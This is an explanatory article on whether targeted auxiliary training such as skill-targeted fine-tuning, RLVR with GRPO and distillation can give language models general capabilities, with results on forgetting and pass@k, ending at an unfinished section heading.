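# Whether targeted auxiliary training can give language models general capabilities beyond pretraining

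## What is auxiliary training, and what is claimed for it?

A large language model is a neural network that learns first by predicting text. This first stage, pretraining, gives the model broad knowledge and many skills, but it leaves gaps because some skills rarely appear in writing. Auxiliary training is added training aimed at those gaps. A person or program identifies what the model cannot do reliably, makes practice material for it, and updates the model on the results. The material can be exercises with worked solutions, demonstrations by people or other models, or simulated tasks that the model attempts and a program scores. AI companies now do a lot of this training. People disagree about how far it can go. Some expect enough practice to produce a general intelligence, while others expect a long list of separately trained skills with gaps between them.

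### What pretraining teaches and what it misses

Before pretraining, a program cuts an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network starts with random connection strengths, called weights. The essay *Process vs. Product* gives a simple example of training. An untrained network asked to continue "The capital of France is" might produce "toaster". Training then adjusts the weights to make "Paris" more likely and every other continuation less likely, and repeats this trillions of times on different text. Developers train networks to predict the next word in large part because the text already contains the answer, so nobody has to write an answer key.

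*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that each token can teach the model at most about 16 bits of information, or about 11 once the model has learned how common each token is. Most of this information has little to do with reasoning. *Process vs. Product* reports a Microsoft researcher's remark that reasoning comes up only once in every twenty or thirty words; the rest of the training signal goes to facts, grammar, tone and style.

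The larger problem is that people publish finished work. Pretraining data includes the Sherlock Holmes stories but not how Conan Doyle worked out the plots, and working code but not the debugging. The same essay's best example is long multiplication. Schools teach children a procedure and make them practise it, whereas GPT-4 was trained mostly on text in which other people had already done the sums, and it got 3,523 × 5,573 wrong in all ten attempts. That result is from 2023 and isn't evidence about current models, but it shows the kind of gap that reading without practice leaves.

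Researchers have described the gap most precisely in software, since programmers leave better records than most people. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, together with its discussion. As *daVinci-Dev* (2026) points out, it shows which files the programmer changed, but not how the programmer found those files, what they read before editing, or how a failed test made them revise. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) notes that developers typically pretrain on stretches of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, while a whole code repository or its history often runs to tens or hundreds of thousands. So even when the steps of a long job are recorded, the model is trained on them only in fragments. Records of an AI agent calling tools and reading the results are also almost absent from the usual corpora.

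*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model must be trained on the process of solving a problem or can work it out from enough finished solutions. The test used Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers trained two small models from scratch on the same 500,000 puzzles. One was trained on only the best solution to each puzzle. The other was trained on written-out searches by simple search programs, including dead ends and backtracking, and only about 57% of those searches ended in a solution. On puzzles with new numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27%, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on best solutions.

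This result comes from a toy game, and a later result from the same game complicates it. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), a model trained on backtracking also copied the inefficient searches in its training data, while a model trained only on correct answers, with no searches to copy, found shorter routes. The value of training on a recorded process therefore depends on how good that process was.

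Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treated a web page as the compressed outcome of somebody's thinking and tried to restore that thinking to the text. They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, write out the reasoning and background knowledge that pages of mathematics left unsaid, then trained a small model on the pages with these additions. It scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 5.7% for the same model trained on the raw pages. A third version, trained on synthetic step-by-step paraphrases, reached 19.4%, so more of the gain seems to come from spelling things out in steps than from recovering the hidden thoughts.

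### The kinds of training

A base model is the model before the training under discussion, usually straight after pretraining. Developers can then change it in several ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts with the answers they want and train it to predict those answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program does the scoring, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running code against its tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. In earlier work, the score came from a second model trained on people's preferences between answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, says RLVR's main attractions are that it removes the subjectivity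 of those preferences and the cost of collecting them.

Mid-training is continued next-token training on selected data, between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The term has no widely agreed definition, according to *OctoThinker* (2025), which cites secondhand reports that it came from a mid-2024 OpenAI job description. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says the purpose is to strengthen chosen abilities, such as mathematics or coding, while keeping general ones. To preserve those general abilities, developers usually mix in some pretraining data. Singhal and colleagues, for example, used replayed pretraining text for a fifth of their mid-training data.

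Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It can be part of supervised fine-tuning or mid-training, and the Ruan experiment uses a good deal of it.

The last two terms describe learning that happens after the developers have finished training the model. In-context learning means adapting to material in the prompt or working session without any change to the weights, and what is learned is lost when the session ends. Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after deployment, as a new employee does on the job.

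### What auxiliary training is not

Machine-learning papers often use "auxiliary" to describe an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The RLVR recipe in *Tulu 3* has such a term, which subtracts a penalty from each answer's score for drifting away from the model's starting behaviour. This keeps the training stable but gives the model no new task to practise, so it isn't auxiliary training in the sense used here.

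Auxiliary training is also more than additional text. He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, observe that models often gain little or nothing from ordinary fine-tuning on data similar to what they have already seen. Their method starts by having a stronger model list the skills a task needs and tally those the weaker model fails to apply in its answers. Singhal and colleagues, in the NVIDIA paper, make a more direct comparison. They mid-trained one model on 100 billion tokens of software material, once with a small share of records of agents at work and once without, and then fine-tuned both versions identically. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in real codebases, mid-training on natural software data alone added less than one point compared with no mid-training. The version with agent records scored 3.0 points higher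 again. These gains are modest and come from a single model, and the agent records came partly from older teacher models, so this too is partly distillation. But both versions received the same amount of training, and most of the improvement came from what the data contained.

Better prompting also differs from auxiliary training, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The same is true of programs that wrap a model in an outside search procedure. Gandhi and colleagues object that these programs help only while they are running and don't make the model itself better at reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports results for both approaches on grade-school mathematics. In one setting, letting a model redo a step whenever it detected an error raised accuracy from 78% to 80%, while pretraining on solutions that contained mistakes followed by their corrections raised it to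 95%.

### Nesov's proposal

In February 2023, during the debate over the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's new Bing Chat, Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI risk, proposed generating datasets to teach language models skills they do not develop by training on whatever text is available. He thought these skills would bring the decisive gain in capability, and that the model itself could generate the data.

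Nesov's version resembles homework. The model finds or makes up exercises in a subject it is ready to study and does as many as the subject requires. It works through them step by step, corrects its mistakes, and checks even the answers it guessed correctly. Training on the worked exercises should make the skill more reliable and teach the model when it has to reason at length and when it can answer at once. Nesov imagined telling ChatGPT to "study linear algebra" and, after much time and computation, getting back either a ChatGPT that could do linear algebra or a dataset from which a later model could learn it. This would take no human effort beyond the instruction, and the same routine would work for any other topic that was not too advanced for the current model to study.

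Nesov distinguished targeted auxiliary training from training everything at once, in which generated material would enrich the whole pretraining corpus instead of one subject. He thought it was less clear how to do the broader training, and he considered it more dangerous because the resulting model might be less like a human. He expected both approaches to lead to models that could study all the textbooks and research papers and go on to produce new research, but he expected the broader one to get there more suddenly. The experiment by Ruan and colleagues is a small step toward the broader approach, since it adds reasoning to general web pages on mathematics without aiming at any particular test.

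Nesov said his proposal contained nothing a high-school student would not know, and the idea was not new. Ruan and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which models had already improved at mathematics by training on their own successful solutions. Nesov's proposal was broader, with one routine for nearly any subject and no human involvement. He had no experimental evidence that it would work, only a guess that ChatGPT was already good enough. The weak point is error correction, because a model that does not yet know linear algebra has to notice its own mistakes in it, and will train on any it misses. Many other subjects lack the independent checks that are often available in mathematics.

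By 2025 the leading form of such practice was RLVR, which addresses the weak point by having a program do the checking. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training in a year-end review that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. Willison also quotes Karpathy as saying that RLVR gave so much capability for the money that it took over computing power meant for pretraining, and that most of the year's progress came from longer reinforcement learning runs on models of about the same size. RLVR is only part of what Nesov had described, because people still did much of the work of choosing the skills and building the tasks and checkers. In 2026 Nesov estimated that the available computing power had room for about a billion RLVR tasks, and he regarded the automatic creation of those tasks as the step still missing.

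### Four claims

The hope that targeted practice leads to general intelligence combines four separate claims, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for the others.

1. Practice can create skills that pretraining left missing, and does more than steady skills the base model already had in some unreliable form.
2. The skills carry over to tasks nobody trained, or else developers can train so many of them that the sum is broad anyway.
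3. The skills can include coherent agency: pursuing a goal over many steps, choosing the right skill at the right time, and recovering from errors.
4. The system that results deserves the name general intelligence.

A model can learn to fix bugs with one set of tools and do much worse when given different tools for the same job. A coding agent works inside a scaffold, a program that offers the model its tools and passes back the results. Earlier work had found that agent records from a single scaffold transfer poorly to others, so Singhal and colleagues collected records from more than ten scaffolds.

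Skills can also transfer without producing coherent agency. After mid-training on the mixed records, the larger of the two NVIDIA models did better in every scaffold the team tried, which is a modest form of transfer. After full fine-tuning as well, it solved 74.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified but 15.7% of those in DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer software tasks. Its high score on short repairs was not matched on longer work, though the DeepSWE tasks are also harder, so lost coherence may not explain the whole drop.

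AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, shows how the third claim can hold without the fourth. It learned first from 30 million moves by human experts and then from thousands of games against itself, and it beat the world champion. In each game it pursued a single goal through a long series of moves against an opponent trying to stop it, but it could do nothing except play Go. AlphaGo was not a language model. A language model trained to run long software projects would start with far more general knowledge, but being good at completing one kind of task would not make it general either.

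The fourth claim depends partly on what counts as general intelligence, and people dispute whether it must include picking up new skills by itself. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the companies' own spending shows they don't expect their models to learn on the job. If they did, they would have no need to build in a consultant's skill at making slides. He concedes that it may be cheaper to teach such a skill once, during training, than to have every copy of the model learn it again for every customer. If so, companies may build in many skills to save money, and a long list of them doesn't show whether the model could have learned them alone.

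## How does a practice loop train a missing skill?

A practice loop is a cycle of training aimed at a particular weakness. The developer finds what the model gets wrong and prepares exercises that target those errors. The model attempts the exercises, and a verifier, which can be a program, a person or another model, decides which attempts succeeded. Training then changes the weights. Finally, the developer retests the model on the practised skill and on older skills it may have lost, and repeats the cycle if the weakness remains.

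Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training (STAT), a method from He and colleagues at Princeton University, illustrates the first half of this loop well because it differs from ordinary fine-tuning in its diagnosis and exercises. RLVR better illustrates the second half.

### Finding the weakness

He and colleagues tried STAT on three small models. They used the MATH competition problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, and set aside 1,000 of the test problems for diagnosis. The model being trained is called the student, and a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, is the teacher.

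The teacher needs a list of skills before it can identify which are missing. The researchers took a list of 128 skills from earlier work, in which a language model had labelled mathematics problems with the skills they require and then grouped the labels. The number theory skills, for instance, include modular arithmetic, factorization and base conversion. GPT-4o-mini then assigned each problem in MATH up to five skills from the list. The resulting index, the Skill-Map, links each skill to the training problems that require it.

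Next, the student answered the problems set aside for diagnosis. A process reward model, which scores every step of a solution, then flagged the problems the student found difficult. It flagged a problem if the last step's score or the average score across steps was 0.85 or less, or if any earlier step scored 0.7 or less. This method needs no answer key. In a check on one small Qwen model's answers, it caught 92% of the wrong solutions, but about 30% of the solutions it flagged had the right answer. Some of those false alarms may still be useful, because a student can reach a right answer through faulty steps.

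The teacher then read the student's solutions to 500 difficult problems. It judged whether each one was correct, explained any errors, and listed the skills, usually two or three, that the student had failed to apply. The record of these failures is the "Missing-Skill-Profile".

One problem in the paper involves an ellipse with an unknown constant, *k*. The student got the geometry right and reached an equation whose solution is *k* = 2, but then simplified it wrongly and concluded that *k* could take any value. The method that He and colleagues compared with STAT looks for similar problems, so it gave the student more ellipse problems. STAT's teacher recorded the missing skill as solving equations and wrote an exercise on that.

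All three student models in the study failed most often at basic skills such as solving equations, manipulating algebraic expressions and arithmetic. These were not the skills that appeared most often in the training set, which may be why more training on the whole set helped so little.

### Preparing the exercises

STAT has two versions. For every missing skill on every difficult problem, STAT-Sel draws five existing training problems that need that skill, so the skills the student lacks most often get the most practice. STAT-Syn gives the teacher three existing problems that need the skill, and the teacher writes two new ones of similar difficulty, then solves each new problem three times. The researchers kept a new problem only if at least two of the three answers agreed, which is a fairly weak check because a teacher can make the same mistake twice.

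Both versions produced 9,500 question-and-answer pairs covering about 4,000 different problems. The researchers fine-tuned each student on these pairs for three passes. The table shows what percentage of MATH problems each student solved, counting only the 4,000 test problems not used in the diagnosis.

| Student | Before training | Original training set | Teacher's solutions, no targeting | STAT-Sel | STAT-Syn | Reinforcement learning alone |
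|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.0 | 27.0 | 27.8 | 32.4 | 34.5 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.2 | 51.5 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 55.8 | 50.0 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 61.6 |

The fourth column shows a control group of students that also trained on 9,500 pairs with solutions the teacher had rewritten, but whose problems were not chosen to match their weaknesses. They gained less than two points, so the benefit of STAT-Sel did not come simply from copying a better model's explanations.

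In another control, the teacher wrote new problems modelled on training problems that resembled the student's failures, but without a list of skills. The larger Llama model then reached 48.8% on MATH, only 1.4 points below STAT-Syn. Across all nine mathematics tests in the study, STAT-Syn's average lead was 4.2 points. But two of those tests are different years of AIME, a 30-problem competition where one extra solution adds 3.3 points. Without them, the lead shrinks to 2.6 points. Naming the missing skill seems to help, but much of the benefit on MATH came from writing new problems similar to those the student failed.

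The last column shows that targeted exercises did not always work best. For Qwen, reinforcement learning on the ordinary training set beat both versions of STAT. Using STAT before reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score from 61.6% to at most 62.8%. The larger Llama model reached 52.2% with the same combination, compared with 45.4% with reinforcement learning alone.

He and colleagues also ran the loop a second time. They tested the students on altered and harder problems, built a new profile from the failures, and trained again on MATH exercises chosen to match it. The first round had improved scores on the harder problems by only 1 to 2 points, and the second raised the gain to 3 to 4 points.

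### Attempts, checks and the update

STAT uses the student's attempts only to diagnose it, then trains it on solutions from elsewhere, whereas RLVR trains the student on its own attempts.

The update has to take account of how hard the problem is. A pass means little if the model passes nearly every time, and a lot if it almost always fails. Older methods trained a second network, called a value model, to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, replaces that network with a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt receives an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group:

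advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for the simplest case, in which a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 2 succeed. The mean reward is 2/16, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, or about 0.331. Each successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about 2.65, and each failed attempt has one of (0 − 0.125)/0.331, or about −0.38. The update makes the tokens in the 2 successful attempts more likely and the tokens in the 14 failed attempts less likely, and it weights each success about seven times as heavily as each failure. Some programs use the sample standard deviation instead, which gives advantages of 2.56 and −0.37.

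If all 16 attempts fail, the group mean is 0 and every attempt differs from it by 0. The standard deviation is also 0, and *OR Else* (2026) explains that the formula includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Every advantage is therefore 0, so comparing the attempts gives no direction for changing the weights.

| Successes in 16 attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
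|---|---|---|
| 0 | no successes | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | no failures |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare outcomes, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A single success among 16 attempts gets the strongest push in the table, but a group with no successes gets none. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, about 19% of groups of 16 will contain no success. At 1%, about 85% will contain none. Developers therefore need exercises that the model sometimes gets right, and they need another method when successes almost never appear.

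Group size matters for the same reason. He and colleagues used only 4 attempts per problem in their GRPO runs. At a 10% success rate, about two thirds of these groups have no successful attempt to learn from. They suggest that reinforcement learning did little for the Llama models because pass-or-fail feedback is too coarse, but the small groups may also have contributed.

GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a bad step becomes more likely if the final answer is right, and a good step becomes less likely if the answer is wrong. Over many attempts these errors should partly cancel, since good steps appear more often in successful solutions. Standard GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move in one update, and it often adds the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

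### What each training signal teaches

A worked solution shows the model every step, so it can teach something even when all the model's own attempts fail. But the model is practising on text that somebody else wrote, and when it later works alone, it has to continue from its own earlier steps, including the wrong ones. Researchers call training on somebody else's solutions off-policy and training on the model's own fresh attempts on-policy, because "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model's current behaviour.

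A stronger teacher's outputs are also worked solutions, and a developer can generate them in bulk without paying experts. But the student also learns the teacher's habits and any errors the filter misses, and the result depends on how well teacher and student match. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which used a Qwen teacher, a Qwen student lost far fewer of its older abilities than a student from Google's Gemma family.

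A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, whereas each token of a worked solution can teach the model something. But pass-or-fail training requires only a way to check the answer, so nobody has to know how to solve the problem. The model can also keep any method that works. In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, reinforcement learning strengthens every successful strategy the base model already has, while fine-tuning on demonstrations strengthens only the strategies in the demonstrations.

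In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the teacher gives its own next-token probabilities at each point in that answer. The student gets detailed feedback on text it produces itself. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that the method reduces the forgetting that ordinary fine-tuning causes and needs fewer samples and less computation than reinforcement learning.

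*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared training on a teacher's answers with GRPO on three tasks: IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; and the Countdown number game. The teacher was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the researchers kept only its correct answers. After training a model on one task, they measured its average loss in performance on MATH, two safety tests and the other two tasks. A negative loss in the table means a small improvement.

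| Student and task | Teacher's answers: gain | Teacher's answers: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

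The teacher's answers worked better for teaching instruction following, while GRPO worked much better for teaching Countdown. The models differed more in what they lost than in how well they learned the new task.

### What targeted training makes a model forget

A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, so training that improves one can damage others. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. STAT reports only mathematics tests, so it provides no evidence on whether its training causes such forgetting. It also chose the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, based on the MATH score.

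A month before the paper by Chen and colleagues, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reached a similar result in *RL's Razor*. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, trying dozens of settings each for GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. They compared the best combinations of new skill and retained skill that each method could reach. With GRPO, scores on older tests hardly moved as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but scores on the older tests fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

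Their explanation starts from the fact that a task often has many right answers. They illustrated it with a small network trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd by outputting any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, both "4" and "8" counted as correct. Supervised training uses labels that arbitrarily pick some of the acceptable answers, and it moves the network towards them even if the network already favoured another correct answer. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers among those the network already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to where the network started.

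Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance as the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after training, using prompts from the new task. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. They then calculated which correct labels were closest to the small network's original behaviour. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the training algorithm.

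They also tested whether the protection came from learning to avoid failed attempts. A simpler form of reinforcement learning that trains only on the model's successes kept old skills about as well as GRPO did. A method that used both good and bad examples from outside the model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The protection came from training the model on its own current attempts.

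Chen and colleagues agree with that conclusion but add that the attempts have to be fairly recent. When they collected the model's correct answers once, before training, and fine-tuned on those, the model still forgot a lot. When they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. However, they dispute the explanation based on KL divergence, which did not always predict forgetting in their experiments. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that explanation, using a different measure of distance. In that small study, supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation moved a model almost equally far, but it retained 83% of its earlier performance after fine-tuning and 95% after distillation.

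Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) present the strongest challenge to these results in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They argue that much of the damage blamed on supervised fine-tuning comes from training too aggressively. They reran the worst case in the table above, the Llama model trained on MMLU, with different settings. This time the model learned more than in the original fine-tuning run, matched GRPO's score on MMLU, and lost essentially none of its older abilities. In another case, a Qwen model learning to use tools, they lowered the learning rate and used smaller batches of examples. The model gained 1.03 points less on the new task, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, and kept 9.27 points more on the old ones.

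They recommend choosing settings by adding the gain on the new task to the average change across nine older abilities. The average can hide damage, since an 18-point fall in one ability lowers it by only 2 points. Still, the rule is much better than looking at the new skill alone, as He and colleagues did when tuning STAT.

Joshi and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning need not cause severe forgetting, but not that it is always as safe as reinforcement learning. They reran experiments from Chen and colleagues and from later work by Shenfeld and others on a form of on-policy distillation, but not those in *RL's Razor*, where reinforcement learning came out ahead even when the best of dozens of settings for each method were compared. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that low learning rates need many more updates, and that replay, which mixes in pretraining text and is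 already common in mid-training, allows a high learning rate without much forgetting. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes supplementing targeted training with examples from the starting model's own training data and with new examples that the starting model generated for abilities the developers wanted to keep.

Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes models that lose the ability to solve some training problems while they learn to solve others from the same set. Training on one kind of task can cause much larger losses on another. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and its success rate in WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell by 56.4% relative to its starting value. The rate fell by only 11.2% for an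 agent that had first received supervised training that included WebShop. But the supervised training protected only the kinds of task it included, and it made the agent more likely to forget the rest.

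## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

When every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. A model has to solve a problem occasionally before RLVR can teach it to do so regularly, so RLVR may only make existing abilities more reliable, never adding new ones. Researchers have tested this by giving base models hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, base models often solve more problems than their trained versions, though people disagree about what that means.

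### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce on a limited budget of attempts and computation. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours already in this set more likely, and creation if it adds new behaviours to the set. The definition needs a budget because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any sequence of tokens, so with unlimited attempts it could already produce almost any proof, and almost no training would count as creation.

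They call their approach a free-energy perspective, because the mathematics has the same form as a quantity in physics. It applies to reinforcement learning that includes a penalty for drifting from the base model. If such training works perfectly, it ends with these probabilities:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This would raise a success rate of 1% to 99.6%, which would look like a new skill to anyone who saw only the scores. But a model that started out right once in a billion attempts would end up right only about once in 45,000. In practice, the improvement would be even smaller, because training would never sample the correct answer. Many RLVR recipes leave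 out the penalty, which removes the limit on how much the odds can increase, but the model still has to produce a correct answer by chance.

Li and Liu distinguish behaviours the base model produces routinely from those in its "tail", which appear only under repeated sampling. Making either kind more common is elicitation. Other behaviours lie behind a barrier because the model can reach them only through a long run of unlikely steps. Li and Liu argue that training needs search, feedback on intermediate steps, tools or something similar, as well as a reward, to get a model past a barrier. Some behaviours stay out of reach until the model gets new information.

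On this account, supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can create an ability, and reinforcement learning can merely elicit one the model already has. To tell which has happened, researchers need to know what the model could do before training when given many tries, not just which training method was used.

### How pass@k works

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

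pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 14.9% | 92.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 22.6% | 64.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 9.7% |

Nobody knows *p*, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a sample. They generate *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate

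pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, so the formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one success. With four attempts and one success, three of the six possible pairs contain the success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 1/4 into the earlier formula would give about 44%. That shortcut underestimates pass@2 on average, whereas the counting formula is unbiased. A benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all its problems.

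### Where base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only elicits abilities the base model already has. For mathematics, they compared three Qwen base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) and a Llama model (8 billion) with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the six benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the small competition sets. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

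The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, *k*, rose, the base models overtook them, usually when *k* was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. Yue and colleagues also listed which of the 30 AIME 2024 problems each 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve. The base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

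Such a curve is noisier than it looks at the largest *k*. Yue and colleagues set *n*, the number of attempts per problem, equal to that *k*, so a single correct attempt counts the problem as fully solved, and each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. But luck is unlikely to explain the same pattern across several models and many benchmarks.

To check whether the choice of algorithm mattered, they also trained one Qwen model with six different algorithms on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The table shows the percentage solved.

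| Training | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
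| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The RLVR algorithms perform similarly. Yue and colleagues treat the base model's score at 256 attempts as a ceiling, and every algorithm's single-attempt score on the Omni-MATH test problems is more than 40 points below it. So RLVR was still far from making even existing abilities reliable.

The table is weaker evidence that RLVR narrows what a model can solve. With 256 attempts, three of the six algorithms finished very slightly above the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six did on MATH500. Only the long GRPO run shows a clear loss. Between steps 150 and 450, its Omni-MATH score rose 3.2 points with one attempt but fell 4.4 points with 256.

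Yue and colleagues explain the ceiling by comparing language with Go. AlphaGo Zero started from nothing and kept improving. But there are vastly more possible texts than Go moves, so a language model needs pretraining to earn any reward at all, and pretraining also keeps most of its attempts close to what it already knows. The researchers tried to widen the search by sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8. This helped a little at high *k*, but the base model still did better.

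Distillation gave a different result. A Qwen mathematics model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from its much stronger R1 model solved clearly more problems than the original Qwen model at every value of *k*. By Li and Liu's definition this looks like creation, but it came from supervised training rather than reinforcement learning.

### Counting the problems gained and lost

A model's pass@k score can stay the same even when the set of problems it solves changes, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared models question by question. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts on mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles.

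In the main comparison, every model had more questions it could solve only before training than questions it could solve only after. One small model gained 48 of 3,404 questions and lost 175. The two 14-billion-parameter models changed much less, gaining 8 and 16 of 2,950 questions and losing 23 each.

A model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may succeed in one test and fail in the next, so chance can move a question into either group. But if training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so chance alone does not explain the split of 175 to 48. Training has made solutions to the "lost" questions rarer but may not have eliminated them, because a model that fails 8,192 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 1 in 2,700, by the usual 95% confidence bound.

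Wu and colleagues also trained the same Qwen mathematics model on the same problems with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with DAPO. Fine-tuning kept or raised the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved more problems than the fine-tuned model with one attempt (40.8% versus 36.0%) but fewer with 256 (55.2% versus 66.9%). This fits the distillation result, because worked solutions can show a model approaches it would seldom try, while reinforcement learning can only reinforce those it tries.

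### Does longer or earlier training change the result?

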